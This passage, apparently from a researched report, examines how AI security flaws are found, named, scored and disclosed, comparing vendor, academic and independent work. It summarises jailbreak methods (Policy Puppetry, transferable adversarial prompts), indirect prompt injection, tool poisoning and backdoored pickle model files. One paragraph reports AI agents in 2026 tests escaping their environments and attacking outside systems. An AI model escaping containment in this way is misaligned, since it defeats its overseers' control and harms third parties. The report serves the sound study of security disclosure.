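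0DIN's price list puts simple jailbreaks on the same scale as serious software flaws, but near the bottom. It pays more for jailbreaks with a wide reach, a factor that CVSS base scores don't include. A technique like Policy Puppetry would qualify for at least the medium reward because it worked on several companies' models. The scale gives less weight to how dangerous the text is. Under the published examples, a petrol bomb recipe and instructions for a biological weapon could both be "unsafe output" worth $500.

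0DIN also uses submissions commercially, turning them into test prompts for a scanner and an intelligence feed, and it sells software that detects attacks. Huntr's reports similarly helped Protect AI improve its products, but they also led to fixes that anyone could install. 0DIN's customers gain the most if a jailbreak keeps working, because they can test for it while other companies don't know about it.

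### A parallel system for reporting flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a separate system for reporting AI "flaws", a term that covers safety failures and other unwanted behaviour as well as security problems. A researcher would fill in a standard form that names the system and version, explains how to reproduce the flaw, states which of the developer's policies it breaks, and describes how serious it is and whom it might harm.

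The report would go to the developer, which would promise legal protection for good-faith testing. A central body would pass the report to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Under this arrangement, HiddenLayer could have told all eight companies about Policy Puppetry with one report.

Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of publicly reported AI incidents at vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of these problems. A system for reporting them is needed, although the incident figures come largely from news reports, which probably overstate how common these problems are compared with security failures that get less attention. Many companies also build products on other firms' models, which they can't retrain, and researchers may not know which developer to contact. Piao and colleagues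 recommend that these companies forward reports or say whose models they use.

A central body would also attract poor reports. AI-written submissions overwhelmed several bug bounties in 2026, and jailbreak claims are even easier to produce than claims about code. Someone would have to test each claim many times, because a single attempt proves little. The body would need either a large staff or strict rules about which reports it considered.

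Developers have adopted parts of the idea, though some of these practices are older than the proposal. Of the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues considered most supportive of AI reports, five had a dedicated reporting channel. About 67% of policies that mentioned AI offered some legal protection, compared with 18% of those that didn't. Vendors that mention AI tend to have more detailed policies, so the gap may have little to do with concern for people who test models. No central body seems to pass jailbreak reports between developers.

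### When a vendor issues CVEs for its own findings

A security vendor benefits from a long list of severe CVEs. If it is also a CNA, it can write the CVE record and choose its severity score, as JFrog did with PickleScan. The rules limit this by giving the product's own CNA the first chance to issue an identifier and by directing other CNAs to make a reasonable effort to notify the product's maker.

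These checks can fail. In March 2025, huntr and Protect AI published CVE-2024-7959, which described a way to make Open WebUI, a program for running a private AI chatbot, send requests to internal services. Open WebUI disputed the record on 8 July 2026, calling the report out of scope and its severity inflated, according to its *CVE-2024-7959* (2026). The issuer withdrew the record eight days later, after it had been public for almost 16 months. The issuer had also published another CVE and withdrawn it 26 days later without ever telling the project, according to Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-9840*.

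Most of this account comes from Open WebUI, which has its own reasons to prefer fewer CVEs, but the withdrawal of CVE-2024-7959 is on the public record. The change history in NVD's *CVE-2024-7959* also shows that US government analysts answered the CVSS questions the same way huntr did. An outside score therefore did not protect readers from relying on a record that its issuer later withdrew.

Withdrawing a CVE record doesn't undo all the damage. In October 2026, Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* reported that the BaseFortify database still gave CVE-2024-7959 a score of 7.7. An AI-written summary on the same page explained how to exploit the flaw. Another database advised readers of a withdrawn record to upgrade to a patched version that didn't exist.

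AI developers may soon face the same temptation, because their models can find flaws in other companies' software and every discovery advertises the model. CISA wants AI companies to play a larger part in the CVE system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial with tighter limits than ordinary vendors face. A participating company must have people check its findings, and it can't issue a CVE for a product whose maker is already a CNA. For other products, it must let the maker choose a CNA and wait 72 hours before issuing a CVE itself. Similar limits on security vendors would have given PickleScan's maintainer a clearer chance to involve someone other than JFrog.

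### When a developer judges its own model

Developers have the opposite incentive, because a CVE is a public admission of a flaw and a bounty costs money. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), Google's engineers assess each report and its reviewers set the reward. This is normal in the software industry, and engineers who know the product are often best able to judge a report. But judging a report about a model depends more on the developer's definitions than judging one about a path traversal error, because with a model, outsiders can't inspect the code and see an obvious mistake.

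Researchers can challenge a developer's refusal to issue a CVE. If the flaw is already public and the developer refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises CNAs) must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is unpublished and the developer says it isn't a vulnerability, the researcher has to start a dispute. This difference gives an impatient researcher a reason to publish early. The process offers little help with jailbreaks, since the Root would apply the same rules and would probably agree with the developer.

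Under the CVE rules, CNAs should normally accept a developer's statement that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for denials. If a developer denies a vulnerability, a CNA can still publish a record, mark it "disputed" and explain the dispute. In October 2025, some participants in a CVE board discussion wanted a group with several perspectives to settle such disputes. Others preferred to leave both views on the record and let users decide. The dispute over Ray shows the drawback of the second approach, because many scanners ignored disputed CVEs while attackers were using the flaw.

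## Names, timing and press coverage of vendor disclosures

A flaw without a CVE needs some other label, and AI security vendors usually give it a catchy name. A name, a well-chosen date and an article in the business press help the vendor sell its products as well as helping a warning reach the people who should act on it.

### From Heartbleed to EchoLeak

The fashion for naming flaws began in April 2014 with Heartbleed, an error in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. In *Exploiting the Exploit*, Hoffenberg (2014) believed it was the first bug with both a website and a logo. Both came from Codenomicon, a Finnish company that sold security testing software.

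In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues reconstructed the timeline of the flaw's disclosure. A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March, and Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, told Finland's cybersecurity centre on 3 April and bought a web address for the flaw on 5 April. The Finnish centre didn't contact OpenSSL's developers until 7 April, the day they released the fix. Codenomicon had therefore begun preparing its publicity before its report reached the developers, although they already knew about the flaw from Google.

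Shellshock, POODLE, Meltdown and Spectre followed. In 2016 the finders of a flaw called Badlock ran a full marketing campaign for it. According to Red Hat, which sells and maintains open-source software, there was a quick backlash when the flaw turned out to be much less severe than advertised. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, later tried to reduce alarm with a bot that gave CVEs neutral, random names. The bot named one high-risk Chrome flaw "Brisk Squirt", SecurityWeek reported. CERT/CC researcher Leigh Metcalf argued that "not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot*.

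AI security vendors have named some flaws after well-known older ones. LayerX's ClaudeBleed recalls Heartbleed, and AIR's Plugin4Shell recalls Log4Shell, a severe 2021 flaw in widely used Java software. These names encourage readers to compare the AI flaws with the older ones, though the AI flaws may be less serious.

AI security also relies on names to identify vulnerabilities, which was rarely necessary before. Heartbleed had a CVE, so anyone could look up the affected versions. Policy Puppetry has no known CVE, so its name is the only convenient way to refer to it, but nobody keeps an official record of what the name covers or which models still have the weakness.

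### Attention and severity

Within weeks of Heartbleed's disclosure, 64% of American internet users had heard of it and 39% had taken steps to secure their accounts, according to a Pew survey cited in SoS-VO's *Heartbleed*. The name probably helped make the flaw famous, but so did its reach. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that it initially affected between 24% and 55% of popular websites that used encryption.

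Heartbleed's fame also attracted researchers to OpenSSL. People reported 66 flaws in OpenSSL in the 16 or so years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). The rate rose from about four a year to 22. Average severity fell from 2017 onwards, so part of the later increase consisted of less severe flaws.

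Attention is a poor guide to a flaw's severity. Red Hat reviewed the many named flaws of 2020 and found that only two had needed extra explanation for its customers. In 2018, some executives demanded fixes for Meltdown and Spectre within 15 days, before suppliers had released any, according to Dark Reading's *When Perceived Cybersecurity Risk Outweighs Reality*. A flaw in the web software Struts 2 posed a more tangible risk that year but got less of their attention.

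Tenable interviewed security managers and analysts for *Stop the Presses*, and most said that news coverage of vulnerabilities had disrupted their normal work. They knew that coverage didn't measure technical risk, but still had to answer questions from executives and customers. In Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019), Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode said that companies without a mature process for setting priorities fix famous flaws first because they want to look well informed.

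### Whether publicity speeds up fixes

Codenomicon's chief executive credited Heartbleed's name and logo with the quick response, according to CMO's *Marketing experts highlight brand lessons in Heartbleed security flaw*. Secunia, a Danish vulnerability research company, said in CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities* that more than 100 software makers had patched 600 products within 40 days of the Heartbleed news. After OpenSSL announced less famous flaws that August, makers patched only 75 products in 100 days, although Secunia estimated that about 200 needed patches.

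But another Secunia figure, in The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015), doesn't fit the pattern. An OpenSSL flaw from June 2014, also much less famous than Heartbleed, led to patches for 800 products. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a name from the effects of severity, ease of attack and the number of products affected.

The best evidence comes from Durumeric and colleagues, who compared Heartbleed with a 2008 flaw in the Debian operating system's copy of OpenSSL that made encryption keys easy to guess. Server operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster and kept up a faster pace. The researchers thought that publicity had helped, but said the exact causes were "difficult to determine". Operators' habits may also have changed in the six years between the two flaws. Operators were slow to patch an even older OpenSSL flaw, from 2002. More than two-thirds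 of the vulnerable servers in Rescorla's study, *Security holes... Who cares?*, were still unpatched after two weeks.

Heartbleed is a plausible case of publicity speeding up a fix, but the effect wore off. Among the million most popular websites, the share of encrypted sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5% to 3.1% between 9 April and 4 June, with little progress after the first two weeks. Few operators took the less publicised step of replacing their security certificates. Only 10% of the sites still vulnerable after two days did so within the next month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which gave them no protection. Ten years later, about 60,000 servers still ran a vulnerable version, according to Dark Reading.

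Publicity also reached attackers. Durumeric and colleagues found no sign of attacks before the announcement, but detected attempted attacks from almost 700 sources afterwards, the first within 24 hours.

The researchers also tested the simpler approach of writing directly to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They began three weeks after the announcement and sent the messages in two waves, so that they could compare operators who had received one with those who had not. The messages increased patching by 47%, even though almost everyone in the industry had already heard of Heartbleed. A vendor that finds thousands of exposed AI servers could do the same, whether or not it names the flaw.

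Several studies suggest that publication itself speeds up fixes. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites an estimate that immediate disclosure leads software makers to release a fix 35 days sooner, and *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study with a similar conclusion. Ayala and colleagues cite earlier work in which maintainers fixed flaws faster if the flaws had a CVE. None of this work tests whether a catchy name speeds up fixes further.

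Grzonkowski (2024), in *Unveiling Cybersecurity Impact*, studied publicity after a fix exists. He compared threat reports with how often Tenable's scanners detected the flaws they mentioned, and saw some effect for 38 of 60 reports. Detections can fall because people install fixes or rise because more people start looking, so "some effect" can mean either. He did not compare named flaws with similar unnamed ones.

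No such comparison seems to exist for AI flaws either. For many AI products, publicity can't get users to install fixes sooner, because the provider updates the service for everyone. Microsoft had patched EchoLeak before the name became public. A famous name could help more with flaws in software such as Ray, whose users have to secure their own servers.

### The launch of huntr and the Policy Puppetry article

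Protect AI announced the new huntr on 8 August 2023, during the week of Black Hat USA, one of the largest security conferences. The announcement's first paragraph gave the company's sponsorship level (silver) and booth number (2610). Protect AI was also sponsoring the AI Village at DEF CON, the hacker conference that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas. The company's head of threat research was to chair a panel there on 11 August about finding AI flaws for money.

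Protect AI's promotion of its bug bounty and booth was mostly harmless. The bounty needed bug hunters, thousands of whom were in Las Vegas that week, and a booth number doesn't mislead anyone about a flaw. Less helpfully, Protect AI also cited a statistic from the software company Synopsys that more than 40% of certain codebases contained high-risk vulnerabilities. The category combined AI with "Big Data" and business intelligence, which includes ordinary sales reporting, so the figure didn't measure how risky AI software was.

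HiddenLayer published Policy Puppetry on Thursday 24 April 2025. The RSA Conference, another of the industry's largest events, opened in San Francisco the following Monday. Forbes' *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM’s Safeguards* (2025) appeared on the day of release and quoted four people at HiddenLayer, so the company had probably briefed the writer in advance. This is normal practice and gives journalists time to understand technical work and to ask outside experts or affected companies for comment, but the article quoted nobody from outside HiddenLayer.

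The article also recommended two HiddenLayer products by name. TechSpective published the same text, so the two articles count as one source.

The headline distorted the evidence because it suggested that a single prompt had defeated every leading model. The article itself said "nearly every" major model and acknowledged that some newer ones required changes to the prompt, as three of the 21 had in HiddenLayer's tests. It also raised the possibility of leaked patient data, factory downtime and unsafe aircraft maintenance, although HiddenLayer had reported tests only of harmful text and leaked system prompts.

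### Dates of named AI disclosures

The table covers 11 named disclosures from vendors mentioned so far, all of which can be dated to at least the month from press coverage. NeuralTrust's Echo Chamber appears twice because the company announced it separately for two models. The "nearest conference" is either the RSA Conference or Black Hat USA, whichever was closer in date. A dash means that the answer is unclear from the coverage.

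| Name and finder | Fixed | Publicised | Nearest conference | CVE | Product pitch in the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, Oligo | No; owner disputed the flaw | 26 March 2024 | 41 days before RSA | CVE-2023-48022 | — |
| ShadowLogic, HiddenLayer | No single product to fix | October 2024 | About 2 to 3 months after Black Hat | None known | — |
| Tool poisoning, Invariant Labs | No general fix | 1 April 2025 | 27 days before RSA | None known | Yes |
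| Policy Puppetry, HiddenLayer | None known | 24 April 2025 | 4 days before RSA | None known | Yes |
| EchoLeak, Aim | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 41 days after RSA | CVE-2025-32711 | — |
| Echo Chamber on Grok 4, NeuralTrust | None known | 11 July 2025 | 22 days before Black Hat | None known | — |
| AgentFlayer, Zenity | ChatGPT patched; date not given | August 2025 | At Black Hat | None known | — |
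| Echo Chamber on GPT-5, NeuralTrust | None known | 8 August 2025 | 1 day after Black Hat | None known | — |
| ShadowRay 2.0, Oligo | No; same flaw as ShadowRay | November 2025 | Over 3 months after Black Hat | CVE-2023-48022 | — |
| The Mother of All AI Supply Chains, OX | Several applications patched; protocol unchanged | 15 April 2026 | 20 days after RSA | 10, in separate applications | — |
| Plugin4Shell, AIR | Users told to update; date not given | September 2026 | About 1 to 2 months after Black Hat | — | — |

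Three of the 11 came out during one of the two conferences or within a week of it. Those periods cover about 38 days a year, so if the dates were random, about one disclosure would fall in them on average, and three or more would in roughly one sample of this size in ten. One of the three, NeuralTrust's test of GPT-5, came out the day after OpenAI released the model. The sample includes only disclosures that attracted enough attention to be covered here, so it can't show that vendors in general time their findings for conferences.

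Findings can also appear at conferences for innocent reasons. Organisers choose speakers months ahead, and researchers often keep the details for the talk. Under the usual 90-day disclosure period, a researcher who reports a flaw on 5 May, soon after the RSA Conference, can publish on 3 August, just in time for Black Hat.

Timing is a problem if a vendor delays a warning users need while it waits for an audience. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the publication date with the dates of the private report and the fix. Of the 11, only EchoLeak has both an exact publication date and a known month for the fix. Aim published within about six weeks of the fix, and Microsoft's customers didn't need to do anything in the meantime.

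### Annual threat surveys

Vendors can also get press coverage without finding a flaw, by surveying companies about AI security and publishing the results. HiddenLayer publishes an annual *AI Threat Landscape Report*. It announced the 2026 edition as "Spotlighting the Rise of Agentic AI", and the copy of the Forbes article on its website lists this announcement alongside one for a new product that secures AI agents. HiddenLayer therefore benefits when its report makes agents look dangerous, although the overlap doesn't prove bias, since a company naturally builds products for the risks it considers important.

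The wording of a question can make a large difference. Suppose a vendor surveys 200 security managers. At 20 of their companies, an attacker misused an AI system last year. At another 50, the only problem was an employee pasting confidential text into a chatbot, and 50 managers aren't sure whether anything happened. The vendor could report any of these results:

| What the vendor counts | Share of companies |
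|---|---|
| An attacker misused an AI system | 10% |
| The company had an "AI security incident" | 35% |
| The company had an incident or "cannot rule one out" | 60% |

All three are accurate, but a press release is likely to lead with the last.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. People who agree to answer questions about AI security may be unusually worried about it, and a vendor's own customers have already decided to pay for protection. Careful pollsters explain whom they asked. For its Heartbleed survey, Pew Research Center reported that it had telephoned 1,501 American adults between 23 and 27 April 2014, in English and Spanish, and gave margins of error. Of the 1,303 internet users in the sample, 897 had heard of the flaw, and Pew asked only them about its impact. If 500 of them had said they were worried, that would be 56% of those asked but only 38% of the internet users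 in the sample.

Readers need the same details to interpret a percentage from HiddenLayer's report. A claim about breaches involving AI agents, for example, means little unless they know who chose the respondents, how the question defined a breach, and how many of the companies used agents.

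## Vendor research compared with academic and independent work

Press coverage measures how well a vendor promotes its research, which is a poor guide to what the research contributes. Four other measures are more useful:

- New knowledge is anything important that nobody had published before.
- Verifiability is how easily outsiders can check the finding.
- Repairs are the fixes, removals and safer settings that followed.
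- Use by others is what other people have built on the work, such as a tool, a test or an agreed term.

Counts of CVEs, citations or headlines are each misleading on their own. Ten path traversal errors can receive ten CVEs, while a new attack that works on every chatbot may receive none. Citation counts favour academics, since a company that installs a fix has no reason to cite anyone. They also miss earlier work that researchers fail to acknowledge, as when HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic without citing the academics who had already hidden backdoors in a model's structure.

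News articles can credit the wrong person with discovering a vulnerability. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists a 2022 article in The Register that said data scientist Riley Goodside had discovered prompt injection, but Preamble, an AI security vendor, had reported it to OpenAI four months earlier.

### Who published first

People knew that pickle files could run code long before anyone sold protection for AI models. *Exploit for a security hole in the pickle module for Python* (Epler, 2002) gave a working attack on early versions of Python. In March 2011, Nelson Elhage described a project that accepted pickle files from strangers over a network in *Exploiting misuse of Python's "pickle"* (2011), a post on his blog Made of Bugs. He wrote that few of the friends he asked knew how easy such a service was to attack. The same year, *Sour Pickles*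 (Slaviero, 2011) already called the problem a "known flaw" and contributed a guide to writing reliable attacks, along with tools.

Trail of Bits applied the warning to machine-learning models in *Never a dill moment* (2021). It released Fickling and demonstrated an altered PyTorch model that sent the user's files to a remote server when loaded. Trail of Bits had raised its concerns with PyTorch's maintainers that January. The maintainers replied within two days that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from.

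Almost two years later, HiddenLayer's *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022) showed that a model file could carry malware. Two weeks after that, the company's *Pickle Files* (2022) presented three files carrying intruders' tools and gave rules for detecting similar files. The purpose of the three files was unclear, but they were better evidence of attackers' interest than another demonstration would have been. Protect AI later scanned millions of model versions.

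HiddenLayer researchers Schulz and Bonner (2024) acknowledged the earlier work in *We R in a right pickle with all these insecure serialization formats*, telling a Black Hat audience "It's been done!" and crediting Slaviero. Their newer contribution was to show that the format R uses for saved data could also run an attacker's code. R, a programming language popular with statisticians, had only one previous CVE. Its developers released a fix, but Schulz and Bonner found ways around it.

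Consultancies can also overstate how new their work is. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) introduced a "new" technique in which a pickle file alters the model itself, so that the attack harms the model's users. The consultancy had already mentioned this possibility in 2021, and the 2024 work added three worked examples.

Academics were well ahead of HiddenLayer on jailbreaks that transfer between models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used an automatic search to find text that made models answer many harmful requests. The researchers ran the search on small open models whose internal calculations they could inspect, but the same text also worked on commercial models without that access. It succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on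 Claude. The researchers shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and released their code.

HiddenLayer announced Policy Puppetry 21 months after Zou and colleagues published their attack. McCauley and colleagues extended the idea to newer models from more companies, with a prompt that a person could write by hand. But Zou and colleagues had provided better evidence, because they reported success rates. They also offered a testable explanation, suggesting that their attack worked especially well on GPT models because Vicuna, one of the small models they used to search for attack prompts, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

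Preamble has the best claim to having reported direct prompt injection first. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the finding private until 22 September. By then Goodside had published his own examples, and Willison (2022) had named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credited Jon Cefalu of Preamble with first reporting the attack and Goodside with making it public.

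Preamble warned OpenAI about prompt injection in a private report, so nobody else could learn from it. The public debate began with Goodside and Willison. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to stop older attacks on websites but had no reliable defence against this one. Preamble now uses its discovery in its marketing, but concedes in *5 Years of Defending AI* that prompt injection was not a critical threat to customers in 2022, when models had little connection to outside systems.

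In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) explained why those connections would make prompt injection dangerous. They introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023, demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications, and published their prompts. They also predicted attacks on email assistants and on models that keep memories between conversations. Two years later, Aim Security demonstrated the email scenario with EchoLeak, an attack on a product that thousands of companies used. Invariant Labs applied the idea in a new setting and named it tool poisoning. Greshake and Endres both listed the firm sequire technology as an employer, so the credit doesn't belong to universities alone.

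### Where each group has led

Vendors have led most clearly in research based on evidence from live systems, which academics can rarely access. Oligo found intruders' commands on Ray clusters, and Sysdig watched attackers break into Langflow. Aim's work on EchoLeak is also a strong example because the attack removed the need for the user to click anything, and Microsoft confirmed and fixed the flaw.

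Independent researchers have often found weaknesses in popular products before vendors did. Johann Rehberger found an email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024, almost a year before Aim reported EchoLeak. Willison has contributed mainly by explaining attacks in terms that others can use. Noma, for example, counted how many MCP servers had the abilities that Willison called the "lethal trifecta" when combined.

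Academics have done better than vendors at careful comparisons, such as the tests in which free scanners missed new attacks. Government institutes are also good at this and can often test models from rival developers by the same method, as Davies and his colleagues did when they measured how long it took to break each model.

### Conditions of work

Much of this pattern follows from what each group can see and how quickly it can publish. A vendor can watch attacks on its customers and post a warning the same day. Academics usually wait months for peer review, although they can release a draft first. Reviewers can ask for failed attempts and for citations to earlier work, but they don't catch everything. Chouldechova and colleagues found published research that compared results from 392 tries with results from a single try.

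Academics also publish more of their data than vendors do. Kellas and colleagues released the code for PickleBall and assembled a dataset of models for testing tools like it, while Protect AI published only totals from its scans. Vendors sometimes have good reasons to withhold data, such as keeping customers' logs confidential.

Null results are especially scarce in vendor research. Suppose a vendor tries an attack on ten assistants and it works on two. A post about only those two would be accurate, but readers wouldn't learn that the attack failed on the other eight. Academic journals also tend to prefer positive results, but researchers on a university salary don't need their results to help sell a product.

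A vendor may also hesitate to embarrass a paying customer. Outsiders can't measure this effect because vendors seldom publish full customer lists, so a vendor's silence about a product could mean that it is safe, that nobody tested it, or that its owner pays the vendor. Some academics also have conflicts of interest because they depend on developers for money or access. These conflicts don't always prevent criticism, since two of Zou's co-authors worked at Google DeepMind and the team still reported a 66% attack success rate against Google's model. Independent researchers have no clients to protect, but they may have little money for large tests and no lawyer if a company threatens them.

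When vendor employees publish peer-reviewed papers, reviewers can check their methods, but the employer may still choose the topic and withhold the data. University researchers can also have commercial jobs. One of Kellas's co-authors at Purdue University also works for Socket, a software security company. The paper's code is public, which matters more for verifying the work than his second job does.

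### Contests and hired evaluators

Contests solve some of these problems because the organisers choose the targets and judge the results. Pwn2Own, which pays researchers for successful attacks on widely used products, added an AI category in 2025. According to Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), the May 2026 contest offered 13 AI targets, and researchers attempted ten. Both attempts on the programming tool Cursor succeeded. The results also include failures, which vendors' own posts seldom record. The only team to attack Oracle's Autonomous AI Database failed, as did one of the five teams that attacked OpenAI's Codex.

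The results still don't show how secure each product is. The organisers had too many applicants to admit them all, and more teams than expected withdrew. A program that changes often may also survive because an update breaks an attack that took weeks to prepare. Pwn2Own is good at getting flaws fixed, since the organisers report each one to the product's maker, and the 2025 contest led to CVEs for the Redis database and Nvidia's Container Toolkit. Outsiders don't get the details until the disclosure period ends. Trend Micro, which runs the contest, is itself a vendor, and one of the 2026 winners worked for IBM's security research team.

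Model developers also hire firms to test models before release and publish some of the findings in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. These firms may be able to test an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off, which few outsiders can do. Their findings can include useful null results, such as a long search that found no universal jailbreak. But the developer pays for the test and writes the system card, so readers may not learn what the developer left out.

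In 2026, models left test environments run by one of these firms, Irregular. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in OpenAI's own tests that July. Agents used a previously unknown flaw to leave their environment and then attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Hugging Face and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, independently confirmed what the agents had done. Lbath and colleagues add that models from Anthropic, Meta and other developers have since behaved similarly, sometimes during outside evaluations. The victims' records make this unusually strong evidence of what the models can do. The incidents also show that a badly isolated test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

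### When AI systems find the flaws

Confirmed code flaws are the most verifiable kind of vendor research, and AI systems can now do much of the work of finding and proving them. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI agents, without human help, can find and prove flaws in real software about as accurately as experts. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

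The results in Trend Micro's account of Pwn2Own seem less impressive, because contestants who used AI to look for flaws reported many false alarms. The two findings are compatible because Lbath and colleagues measured the accuracy of a system's final results, after it had discarded its false leads, and concentrated on the best systems.

The number of published CVE records rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool, so nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused. The number of credited finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits went to people or organisations that had never received one before.

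A long list of CVEs is weaker evidence of a vendor's skill than it used to be. Someone else is also more likely to find the same flaw. The usual 90-day delay before publication is based on the assumption that this is rare, and one older estimate put the chance at about 5.7% a year. But in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. A vendor that holds back a finding for a conference now takes a bigger risk with other people's security.

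Repairs haven't kept up with discoveries. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws to outside maintainers:

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 94% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by a firm first | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The programmes differ in their targets and in how long maintainers have had to respond, so careful selection may explain only part of the gap. Still, maintainers have limited time, and a vendor that checks its findings and supplies a fix will usually help them more than one that sends a longer list. Code owners have a further advantage because they can both search for flaws and repair them themselves. CVE records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times.

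Many claims about what AI can find or fix come from the companies that build it. Lbath and colleagues grade a developer's own claim lowest, a claim with checkable details higher, and independent confirmation highest. Claims that AI can check its own fixes mostly receive the lowest grade. The study is a preprint that used AI agents to collect and score sources, although two of its authors reviewed every result on its map of AI abilities.

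Automation threatens some kinds of vendor research less than others. An AI system that reads source code can't detect an attack on a customer's private server without the logs. It can generate jailbreaks easily, but someone still has to establish whether the answers they produce are harmful and how often the attack works.

### How the kinds of evidence compare

These ratings are judgements about typical vendor reports, and a single report can do much better or worse:

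| Kind of evidence | New knowledge | Verifiability | Repairs | Use by others | Where the measures agree or clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed code flaws | Low; mostly familiar errors | High | High, though many huntr reports showed no fix | High, through CVE alerts | Very useful, but seldom new |
| Scans of model files | Medium; shows how common risky files are | Low without a list of files | Medium; sites remove some files | High; Hugging Face displays scan results | Widely used, but hard to check |
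| Jailbreak demonstrations | Low to medium | Low to medium | Few known | High in the press, lower in research | Attention far exceeds the evidence |
| Measured success rates | Medium | Low if the prompts and judge are private | Few known | Medium; buyers and journalists compare models | Precise figures can hide weak methods |
| Attacks on deployed products | Medium to high | Medium; depends on the owner | High when the owner confirms the flaw | Medium | All four broadly agree for EchoLeak |
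| Observed exploitation | High | Low to medium; the logs are private | Medium to high | High; defenders know what to fix first | Most valuable when urgent, but hard to check |
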